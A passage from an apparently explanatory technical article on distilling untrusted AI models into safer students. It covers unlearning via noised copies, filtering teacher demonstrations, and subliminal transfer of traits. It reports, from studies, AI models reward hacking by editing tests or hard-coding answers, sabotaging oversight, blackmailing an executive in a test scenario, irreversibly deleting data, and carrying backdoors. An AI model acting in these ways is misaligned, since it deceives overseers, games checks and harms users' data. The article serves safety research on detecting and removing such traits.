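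The suppression is shallow, and brief training on multiplication and division restores the ability. So Lee and colleagues distilled the suppressed model into a student with random weights. Under the same retraining attack, the students relearned the ability much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. The attacks were demanding, with up to 500 steps at ten different learning rates and the attacker's best result counted at each point.

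The result depended on the quality of the teacher. Another unlearning method left the arithmetic teacher with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and 6.8% on the operations it was supposed to unlearn. This teacher's student resisted relearning better than the teacher did, but the improvement was smaller.

Training from random weights costs about as much as training the original model. To save compute, the researchers started from a damaged copy of the suppressed model instead. They call the method UNDO, short for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". The student's initial weights are

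$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to erase and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and gains a small random amount. With both set to 1, nothing of the old model remains. Distillation then repairs the copy until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or until it has gone through the original training data once.

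The paper measures robustness as

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where each $P$ is a model's performance on the unwanted task after the attack. Suppose that an attack restores multiplication to 80% accuracy in an ordinarily unlearned model, 35% in the repaired copy and 20% in a model that never saw multiplication before the attack. Then $R = (35-80)/(20-80) = 0.75$, so the method has achieved three quarters of the protection of retraining on filtered data. (These three accuracies are invented.)

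More damage made the model more robust but required more repair. For Korean, even $\alpha = 0.2$ slowed relearning noticeably, and the gain grew roughly in line with the compute. For arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55 to have a meaningful effect. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute.

The saving in labels was much larger. Retraining on filtered data requires labelling every document in the training set. UNDO needs labels only for the unlearning step, which used about 0.01% of the data. The distillation step can use unlabelled text, because the suppressed teacher supplies the right behaviour for both wanted and unwanted material.

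Results were weaker on dangerous knowledge. The researchers applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and tested it on WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge useful for biological and cyber weapons. Relearning slowed in every configuration they tried. But they had the resources to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion Google had used to train the model, and this was too little to repair heavy damage. The table shows post-repair scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question.

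| Share of the weights erased ($\alpha$) | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

At $\alpha = 0.6$, the repaired model did no better than guessing. At 0.25, the value used in the main test, other robust unlearning methods offered a similar balance between safety and ability. Lee and colleagues expect a developer with more compute and the original training data to do better, which is plausible because the Korean model needed only about 35% of its training data to recover from an $\alpha$ of 0.6, and the arithmetic model about 20%. But English and Korean are also easier to separate than, say, finding a software vulnerability to fix it and finding one to exploit it. The student learns what the teacher still does, so the method is only as precise as the unlearning that comes before distillation.

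Greenblatt's plan to train the teacher not to cheat on some tasks and then distil it has the same structure, as he points out, although the two proposals arose independently. But a damaged copy is less attractive in his setting, because it retains part of a model that the developer distrusts, and the developer may not know which propensity to attack when testing whether enough of it has been removed.

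### Related and unrelated students

The teacher's own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning is an easy student to train because reinforcement learning usually changes a model only a little. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed example texts. Among the many models that can solve a new task equally well, reinforcement learning favoured those close to the starting model in KL divergence, while supervised fine-tuning could end up arbitrarily far away. Models lost more of their earlier abilities the further they moved. A student that starts from the earlier checkpoint has only a short distance to move, so it should keep more of its abilities.

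The same closeness also helps hidden traits pass from teacher to student. In experiments by Prasanna and colleagues, students that shared the teacher's base model admitted to the teacher's secret habits in 65% of answers at their peak, against 18% for a smaller student with a different base. The researchers wanted the habits to transfer, because a student that admits to them reveals what its teacher is hiding. For that purpose, they now recommend the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, but warn that in a frontier model it may already have some of the skills needed to evade an audit. For a developer who wants a student without the teacher's hidden habits, the same results are a reason to look for a less closely related model.

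An unrelated student has a different problem. Training it on the teacher's text, which is called off-model supervised fine-tuning (SFT), can make it less capable. Redwood Research studied this in 2026 in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*. The researchers trained various students on various teachers' answers to everyday chat questions, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores for following instructions and for multiple-choice knowledge mostly held up. Some students became much worse at mathematics problems that take long reasoning, with greater losses on the harder problems. Removing the few simple mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference.

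Imitating a less intelligent teacher can contribute to a student's loss of ability, but Qwen students (from Alibaba's family of open models) also lost ability when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both of which are stronger. The damage depended little on how improbable the text was for the student. A teacher's lists of three-digit numbers were more improbable than its chat answers but did much less harm.

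Another experiment makes general damage to the weights unlikely. The researchers trained students on a mixture of answers in the student's own style, labelled mode A, and answers in the teacher's style, labelled mode B. After training, the students did worse at mathematics in mode B but not in mode A. They still had the ability but did not use it when writing like the teacher.

The researchers think the students lost ability because they reason badly in an unfamiliar style. Qwen models normally set out mathematics with formatted equations and headings, but stopped after training on text from a small Llama model, which rarely uses them. Three results support this explanation. Starting a student's answer with a passage in its old style improved its performance. Reasoning models kept their ability when the training covered only their final answers and not their reasoning. The strongest evidence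 is that a little training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of its mathematical ability, even though those answers were unrelated to the test problems.

When the researchers trained all the weights instead of only a small add-on, the Qwen students recovered fully, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama student remained somewhat impaired. Reinforcement learning on mathematics did not consistently restore ability. Giving a degraded student 64 tries at each problem narrowed but did not close the gap with the original model.

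These students learned from chat, so they had no chance to learn the teacher's mathematics. In experiments by Prasanna and colleagues, 40% of the data consisted of a Qwen teacher's solutions to olympiad problems, and the mathematics accuracy of a Llama student with 70 billion parameters fell early in training, then rose above its starting level. An unrelated student can therefore gain a skill that the demonstrations teach directly, but it may get worse at skills they leave out. For a developer who wants a generally capable agent, broad demonstrations are therefore more important with an unrelated student than with a closely related one.

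Some of the loss is also avoidable. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the damage to general ability while the model still learned its new task comparably well. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* tested training a model on its own earlier text as a remedy. The student in that work was the untrusted model. It had a backdoor, a bad behaviour set off by a secret trigger, which the researchers tried to remove by training it on another model's text. A short final round of training on text the student had written before this training often restored its ability with little return of the backdoor, but the post warns that such text could also bring back hidden traits.

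That danger should be smaller in Greenblatt's procedure, because the student starts as the model the developer trusts. The remaining risk comes from the teacher's text, which can pass on some traits even when the student has an unrelated base model. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, a simple preference for one animal passed from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes a pretrained student that picked up some of its teacher's traits even after researchers had removed the examples that mentioned those traits.

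## Selecting and filtering the teacher's demonstrations

A developer can set a capable teacher any task and keep only the work worth copying. If a teacher debugs well but edits the tests when it gets stuck, for example, the developer can choose bugs it can fix without editing the tests, collect ten attempts at each, and discard every attempt that changes a test file.

Choosing tasks involves a trade-off. A teacher behaves best on tasks where it has little to gain by misbehaving, but demonstrations from those tasks contain few examples of resisting temptation. A student trained on them behaves like its starting checkpoint when temptation arises. Tasks with contradictory tests would teach the student more about resisting temptation, but the teacher cheats on most of them, so the filters have much more cheating to catch.

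The teacher next generates trajectories, and the developer filters them, usually starting with the cheapest check. A keyword search can run first, a second model can read everything that passes it, and people can read a sample of what remains. Greenblatt's proposal for Redwood Research describes such a hierarchy, with a cheap AI pass at the bottom and possibly human judgement at the top. Filtering also discards useful material. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that failed attempts may show how to diagnose a mistake and recover from it.

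In ordinary use, most filters look for other faults. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists checks on its reasoning data for licences, truncated or empty answers, accuracy in areas such as code, mentions of which model wrote the text, heavy repetition and stray Chinese. Most removed about 1% of a dataset or less. However, a set of about 75,000 real user conversations lost 48% at the stage where the developers dropped exchanges tagged as unsafe. Dropping an unsafe request also drops any good refusal it received, so refusals have to come from other data. None of the listed checks looks for an agent that got the correct result by improper means.

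### Filtering by test results

The commonest filter for coding data keeps an attempt if it passes the tests. Unfortunately, passing the tests is what a cheat is for. If a fraction $h$ of attempts cheat, every cheat passes, and honest attempts pass with probability $s$, then the fraction of cheats in the filtered data is

$$h' = \frac{h}{h + s(1-h)}.$$

Suppose 10% of attempts cheat, and all of those pass the filter. On easy tasks, where 95% of honest attempts also pass, cheats make up about 10.5% of the attempts that remain. On hard tasks, where only 20% of honest attempts pass, they make up about 36%.

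Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, measured how much harm a few such cheats can do. Their task gives a model some numbers and asks for an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the problem file and the test file, so it can pass by finding the expression, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always succeeds. The researchers can tell these apart exactly because they check the expression against the original problem.

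The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, were cheats. After training on this data, the students hardly ever cheated. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, using the test result as the reward, and several began to cheat within 100 steps. Cheating peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had learned to cheat under the same reinforcement learning without the distillation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, so the same data does not affect every student equally.

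A developer who tested these students straight after distillation would have found almost nothing wrong. If training stops there, as it can in Greenblatt's procedure, the habit might never appear, but many developers follow distillation with more reinforcement learning.

Removing some of the cheats still helps. In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the data at 2,000 attempts and varied how many were cheats. One 3-billion-parameter Qwen student levelled off at about 19% cheating when 5% of its data were cheats, and at roughly 45–52% when 10% or 20% were. A small Llama student reached about 80% in every case, but more slowly when the data contained fewer cheats.

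Cheating demonstrations can also affect behaviour unrelated to tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained to hack its rewards became more willing to sabotage oversight, while a comparison model that had not learned to hack became less willing. This is a good reason to filter out demonstrations that cheat, but it doesn't show whether honest demonstrations from a model that often cheats are safe to copy.

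### Judges and human reviewers

A developer can look for cheats more directly by holding back some tests, since a solution written only to satisfy the visible ones should fail the rest. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking, found that held-out tests failed as a detection method in some surprising ways, while language models acting as judges were highly effective. Some cheats failed even the visible tests, as when Claude hard-coded the answers to a few test cases. A filter on test results would discard those attempts, so only the more successful cheats would reach the judge.

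Judges do worse when the evidence is ambiguous. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to judge whether an agent took one. The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. But on a set of mostly difficult cases, each matched the human label in only 19 of 25. Even when the two judges agreed, they matched the human label in only 18 of 23 cases. Two judges can make the same mistakes, so adding a second one gives less protection than their agreement rate suggests.

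*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that when the user in a trajectory missed a hack and accepted the solution, judges often treated this as proof that nothing was wrong. Successful judges tended to quote the offending code. A developer can therefore hide the user's reaction from the judge and require it to cite specific lines.

Filtering demonstrations with a poor detector may work no better than choosing them at random. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions that various detectors had approved. With a good detector, the model recovered much of the real ability it had lost to reward hacking. With a weaker one, it scored 15.4%, about the same as with randomly selected solutions (15.9%) and below its starting score of 19.6%.

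Human reviewers can catch some of what judges miss, but they cannot read every trajectory. If 1.2% of trajectories are cheats, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 30% chance of seeing none ($0.988^{100} \approx 0.30$). A reviewer who finds one learns that the earlier filters missed some cheats, but nearly all the others are still in the data. Random review is therefore better for estimating the quality of the earlier filters than for cleaning the data.

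### Honest solutions from a model told to cheat

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) showed that a student can learn to cheat even from perfectly filtered data, in which every remaining solution is honest.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini small coding problems, each with a set of tests that included a wrong one. The model could pass the wrong test only by adding a special case for it. The system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if that meant adding a special case, and it added one in 28% of attempts. The researchers drew ten attempts at each problem and kept honest ones, as judged by another model. They then checked these by hand and removed two or three solutions with special cases that the judge had missed, which left 146 honest solutions.

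Next they trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions in two ways. When they kept the original prompt, which encouraged cheating, the model cheated less afterwards, as expected. When they removed that encouragement, the model cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one passage, where the task was to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, the model considered a workaround for the wrong test but then wrote the function without it. Once the encouragement is removed, nothing in the prompt explains these thoughts, so the student learns to have them unprompted and may then act on them.

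The same 146 solutions also made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less after the training. But in every model, training without the encouragement led to more cheating than training with it. Subliminal transfer depends heavily on a shared base model, so it probably does not explain the whole effect, though it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini.

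The researchers also report that training on honest solutions without the encouragement produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheats. A commenter pointed out that this comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for cheating, and a model trained that way may mainly learn to cheat when asked. Training on the answers with the reasoning removed would give a more useful comparison, which the researchers agreed would be valuable but had not done. If the effect then vanished, a developer could avoid it by discarding the reasoning, but would lose a good source of skill.

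A teacher that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning is much like GPT-4o-mini with that prompt. It may consider cheating on a task and then decide against it, and a filter that checks only the finished code will pass the whole trajectory, so the judge needs to read the reasoning too. The developer can also change how it generates the data. Azarbal's later work reverses the procedure, generating attempts under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and training on them under more tolerant prompts, which is close to inoculation prompting.

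### A teacher biased towards deletion

Dang, Xie and Younis ran the whole pipeline on agents in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks for which the right response was to delete something, such as a spam account, which gave them a teacher with a strong habit of deleting. They then had it write 400 short plans for harmless tasks that didn't call for deletion, such as reading files and generating reports.

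The researchers discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, which covered words such as "delete", "remove", "purge", "wipe" and "trash". They trained a fresh copy of the same Llama model on the rest, then gave this student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could archive, flag, suspend or delete. The student's first real choice was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

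Part of that rise comes from the format of the teacher's plans rather than from deletion. The plans were about 9 to 14 words long and usually made a single tool call, whereas the original model wrote about 65 words and made three or four. A student trained on such short plans learns to act at once, and sometimes that action is destructive. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a second teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but replaced each destructive tool with a reversible one. Its student is called the format-matched control. Another control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks.

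They also built an environment in which tool calls really execute and the agent can investigate for free before acting.

| Model | Destructive first choice, one-step plan | Destructive first choice, tools execute | Episodes that end in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
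| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Once the agents could investigate, the first choices of both control students were nearly back to normal. The deleting teacher's student was still 20 percentage points above the format-matched control. That gap is the best estimate of how much of the teacher's habit the student inherited. In a third of its episodes, this student irreversibly destroyed something.

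The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% on the one-step tasks. Larger models also showed the effect, with every seed above its baseline. The rate was 33.1% against a baseline of 3.8% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and 22.8% against 6.6% for one with 32 billion. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5% against a baseline of 16.2%, but one of its three seeds fell well below the baseline. The researchers also tested realistic command-line tasks from TerminalBench, using a teacher that gave everyone full access to files. The student did this first in 2 of 26 tasks, a result the researchers do not distinguish from noise.

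Adding a judge did not help. The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the plans that passed the keyword filter and told it to reject any that hinted at disposal. In a small check, it caught all five destructive plans that contained no filtered word. On the real data, it rejected one plan in 1,200, a call to purge records that the keyword filter had missed because of a bug. The students trained on the remaining plans chose destruction 41.8% of the time. That is higher than without the judge, but the difference is well within the spread between seeds, so it gives no reason to think the judge did harm.

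Explicit prohibitions held up much better than defaults. On 20 tasks where the prompt forbade destruction, for example because an account was under a legal hold, students destroyed something in 0–3% of trials in every condition but one, which reached 14.1%. General ability hardly changed either, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. These results are somewhat reassuring for a developer who can state its limits in the prompt. But 3% is far too high for a hard prohibition, and the developer will not have thought to forbid many dangerous actions.

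Dang, Xie and Younis also trained a teacher to behave destructively only when a trigger phrase appeared. The teacher partly learned the rule, but its students inherited none of it. Their rates of destructive behaviour with and without the phrase differed by at most one percentage point. Conditional habits may be harder to pass on, but it is equally possible that the teacher's habit was too weak, since only half of its training examples were destructive.

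A later experiment supports the second explanation, at least for other kinds of trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher had written. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. It was trained on much more information than the deletion students were, with 90,000 sequences and the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. In the same paper, a teacher that always tried to cheat at chess passed on the tendency through lists of numbers alone, in which neither a keyword filter nor a human reader could find anything objectionable. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the original model.

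### What surviving examples can reveal

A filter can add information about the teacher to the data. One of the harmless tasks in the deletion experiment was to record the outcome of an incident review, and the teacher proposed deleting the review file. The filter rightly discarded that plan. The teacher made such proposals so often that the filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of its plans across the three seeds, compared with at most 3 plans in 400 for the control teachers. Only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 prompts still had any plan left. Which prompts are missing therefore depends on how often the teacher proposes deletions, even if every remaining plan is harmless.

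A student could in principle learn from that pattern. Students tended to be more destructive in conditions where the filter kept less data, but the correlation could easily be chance ($p = 0.109$), and a teacher with a stronger habit would both lose more data to the filter and produce more destructive students. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter runs, the filter kept most of the data and the students still learned the habit, so the transfer does not require heavy selection. A clean test would be to have an unbiased model answer the prompts that survived, then check whether a student trained on those answers becomes destructive.

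Selection alone can certainly install a trait when someone does it on purpose. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an ordinary dataset and score each example by how much a chosen system prompt $s$, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, would raise its probability:

$$\Delta(p, r) = \log P(r \mid s, p) - \log P(r \mid p),$$

where $p$ is the example's prompt and $r$ its response. Their main experiments use preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better response $r^+$ and a worse one $r^-$. The score is then $\Delta(p, r^+) - \Delta(p, r^-)$, and they keep the examples with the highest scores. A model trained on the selected examples answers in Spanish, although the original data contained no Spanish.

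To explain this, they represent each example and each system prompt as a vector, so that the log-probability is approximately the inner product

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(p, r), \phi(s) \rangle.$$

An example's score is then its alignment with the direction $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is an empty system prompt. For unrelated examples, these alignments are tiny and can have either sign. They mostly cancel in a random sample but add up in a selected one.

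*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the method to choose 25,000 preference pairs out of 740,000. Training on them made models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random subset did. If the scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, the best 25,000 average about 2.2 standard deviations above the centre and total about 55,000 standard deviations. A random 25,000 would typically total around 160 in either direction, so selection makes the combined push about 350 times stronger.

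These experiments select for a trait. By the same arithmetic, a safety filter that discards text resembling deletion should push the student slightly away from deletion. Selection also works less well on plain demonstrations than on preference pairs, as Aden-Ali and colleagues acknowledge, because demonstrations are less diverse. So a filter applied in good faith probably does more good than harm. The danger is greater if the teacher is scheming and knows the filter's criteria, because it can then influence which examples pass.

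A developer should therefore audit the dataset as a whole as well as its individual examples. The developer can check which prompts filtering has removed and compare the remaining data with data from a trusted model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* offers another check by searching for a prompt that describes what a dataset teaches. This method recovered prompts that reflected the hidden traits in the selected preference data.

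### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* found that replacing the teacher's answers to the same prompts reduced unwanted traits in the student, whereas deleting the relevant examples had almost no effect. The researchers trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 data, varying only the source of the answers. Like its teacher, the student trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed an executive in a contrived test scenario and doubted that the year was really 2026. The student trained on the original Olmo answers largely lacked both traits.

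They then looked for the examples responsible for each trait. For blackmail, the important ones were 540 prompts where one of the models role-played, and for date confusion, 734 prompts where one of them mentioned a date. Each trait disappeared when they replaced Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's, but barely changed when they dropped the prompts altogether.

Deleting an example leaves the student without guidance on that kind of prompt, so it generalises from the nearest remaining examples, which come from the same teacher. A replacement answer shows the student a different way to respond. This matters for another of Greenblatt's suggestions, rerunning a low-compute distillation with some data left out to see which data cause a behaviour. A developer who deleted the role-play prompts without replacing their answers would have wrongly concluded that those prompts had little to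 do with blackmail.

A 2026 replication with open models used as its teacher Gemma 3, a Google model prone to expressing despair when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. Training a pretrained Qwen student on Gemma's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts made the student express more despair too, even after a judge model had removed every exchange with the slightest negative emotion. Removing about twice as many exchanges lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a scale of 0 to 10. The student expressed much less despair than its teacher but still scored above a control trained on a Llama model's answers. Google DeepMind had found that the teacher made little difference to negative emotion in Gemini, so how this trait spreads probably depends on the student and the prompts.

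In the replication, replacing the answers to role-play prompts also reduced blackmail more than deleting the prompts did. A student that learned from another Gemma model blackmailed in about 26% of runs, whether or not its training data included those prompts. When a different model answered them, the rate fell to 8.7%.

Replacement requires a second model that behaves well and can do the work. Such a model is easy to find for role-play, but harder to find for the difficult tasks that made the developer want the untrusted teacher. The developer also has to know which prompts to replace. The DeepMind researchers guessed which ones to replace and checked their guesses with a test for each trait, but a developer would have no such test for a trait they did not suspect.

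## How traits pass through data that does not show them

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a language model can pick up another model's favourite animal by training on lists of numbers the other model wrote. They named the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published under a different title in 2026. They gave a teacher model a system prompt to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any answer that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, without the prompt, on the rest. This student named the owl as its favourite animal more often than it had before fine-tuning.

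The numbers look arbitrary to a person, but they contain information about the teacher's prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a replication with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four animals and 10,000 answers per animal. The untrained model predicted the numbers better with the teacher's prompt (average loss 0.410) than with its ordinary prompt (0.516). An automated search for the prompt that best predicted each dataset found one naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

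Cloud and colleagues also found that students became misaligned after training on number sequences, code or written reasoning from misaligned teachers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the number-sequence experiment in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, and the student gave misaligned answers 29.55% of the time. Teachers that had acquired the trait through fine-tuning rather than from a prompt also passed it on.

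Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student had unrelated base models. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the filter missed some hint about owls, because any capable model could learn from such a hint. The signal seems to depend on how a particular set of weights connects owls with numbers.

### One small step from a shared start

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It becomes able to recognise digits without training on any. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning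 in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this with three extra outputs and measured an average accuracy of 55% over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

A theorem in the original paper explains part of this. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $f_\theta(x)$ the model's outputs on input $x$, before it converts them to probabilities. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own training loss $L_T$:

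$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_T = -\varepsilon\,\nabla L_T(\theta_0).$$

Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output on $x$ responds to a small change in each weight. For a small step, the teacher's outputs change by

$$f_{\theta_T}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x) \approx J_x \Delta_T.$$

The student now takes one gradient step, at learning rate $\eta$, to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

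$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J_x^{\top} J_x\right]\Delta_T.$$

To compare the two directions, take the inner product of the two changes:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x \left\lVert J_x \Delta_T \right\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

An average of squares cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step, whatever inputs the developer chose. The student's step changes the teacher's training loss by about $\nabla L_T \cdot \Delta_S = -\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S$, which is zero or negative. So, to first order, imitating the teacher on noise cannot make the student worse at what the teacher learned. If the student minimises KL divergence instead of squared error, an extra matrix appears between $J_x^{\top}$ and $J_x$, but it does not change the sign.

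For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its liking for owls is $a + 2b$, and its output on some unrelated input is $3a - b$. The teacher's step adds 0.1 to $a$ and 0.2 to $b$, which raises the liking for owls by 0.5 and the unrelated output by 0.1. A student that takes a step of rate 0.1 to match the unrelated output adds 0.03 to $a$ and subtracts 0.01 from $b$. This moves $b$ the wrong way, but the student's liking for owls still rises by 0.01. If a different model has the same formula for the unrelated output, but its liking for owls is $2b - a$, the same step lowers its liking for owls by 0.05. The guarantee therefore does not extend to unrelated models.

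The language-model experiments violate several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the teacher and student each take one small training step from the same weights, and that the student is trained to match the teacher's complete outputs. The owl student took many steps and learned from sampled text, which is noisier. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's outputs are unfiltered, so it does not cover the deletion-biased agents in the previous section.

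The guarantee covers the teacher's training loss as a whole, which matters for safety distillation. Suppose one training step taught the teacher both to debug and to cheat. The student's combined loss cannot rise, but the theorem allows the student to get better at debugging while cheating less. Whether that happens depends on how the two changes overlap in the outputs the student imitates.

The bound allows zero transfer, so nobody could have predicted the owl result from the theorem. If $J_x\Delta_T = 0$ on every training input, the teacher's step does not change the outputs in the data, and the student learns nothing. In the two-weight model, this would happen if the unrelated output were $2a - b$. The theorem does rule out the possibility that matching the teacher on some inputs could push the student away from it elsewhere. The formula also shows that the amount of transfer depends on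 how much the teacher's step changes the outputs the student copies.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, measured how much of the weight change behind a trait is visible in the outputs a student trains on, and found cases close to zero. They trained networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then taught each teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the network as it was before it learned this confusion, and trained only to match the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. In small convolutional networks, almost none of the relevant weight change was visible, and the students learned effectively none of the confusion. In a narrow fully connected network, about 11% was visible, and the student confused the two items about 41% as often as its teacher did. Transfer was lower in wider networks. In principle, a developer could choose training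 data that hide an unwanted trait from the student, but they would need to know the trait in advance.

### From one step to thousands

The theorem does not guarantee that the student's later steps will also go in the right direction, since the derivatives change as the weights change. Kitkana and Arora tested this in the digit network by comparing, at each step, the gradient for imitating the extra outputs with the gradient for recognising digits. The two agreed in direction on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. They then retrained the students, removing the shared component whenever the gradients agreed. Accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, while the students matched the extra outputs just as well as before. The small but persistent shared component therefore accounts for practically all of the transfer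 in this network.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the one-step result differently, by calculating how training on the extra outputs changes the digit outputs. The effect passes entirely through the layers that the two sets of outputs share. Li and colleagues argue that part of this effect continues to push in the right direction over many steps, although other examples and the drifting weights add terms that can strengthen or oppose it.

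The small effects of individual examples also add up in language models. Liu and colleagues scored number sequences much as Aden-Ali and colleagues scored their examples, by how much the teacher's biased prompt raised their probability. Individual scores can be negative, but their expected value over the teacher's own answers is a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes the answers at all. A single sequence's score correlated only weakly with the effect of training on it (0.05 to 0.27). When the researchers sorted sequences into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the group's average score correlated strongly with how far the student moved towards the trait (0.77 to 0.85). This is another reason to audit a dataset as a whole.

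### Which tokens carry the trait

An early explanation, token entanglement, was that the model links certain numbers to certain animals, so training it to write a number linked to "owl" also makes "owl" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that traits still transferred after they excluded the entangled tokens. They traced the signal instead to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens.

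Suppose an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher both read "412, 87," and the first would write 3 next while the second would write 5. The token at that position is a divergence token. Both teachers predict the same commas, so the commas reveal little about which animal a teacher prefers. Divergence tokens are rare, but when Schrodi and colleagues excluded them from the training loss, most of the transfer disappeared. Whether a token is a divergence token depends on the text before it, so a list of suspicious words cannot identify them.

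Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not why learning to write 3 instead of 5 should change a model's answers about owls.

### What the student learns

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes at each token. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Let $h_0$ be the original model's activations and $h_S$ the trained student's. The researchers compute one vector for the teacher's prompt and one for the student's training:

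$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[h_0(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right],$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[h_S(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right].$$

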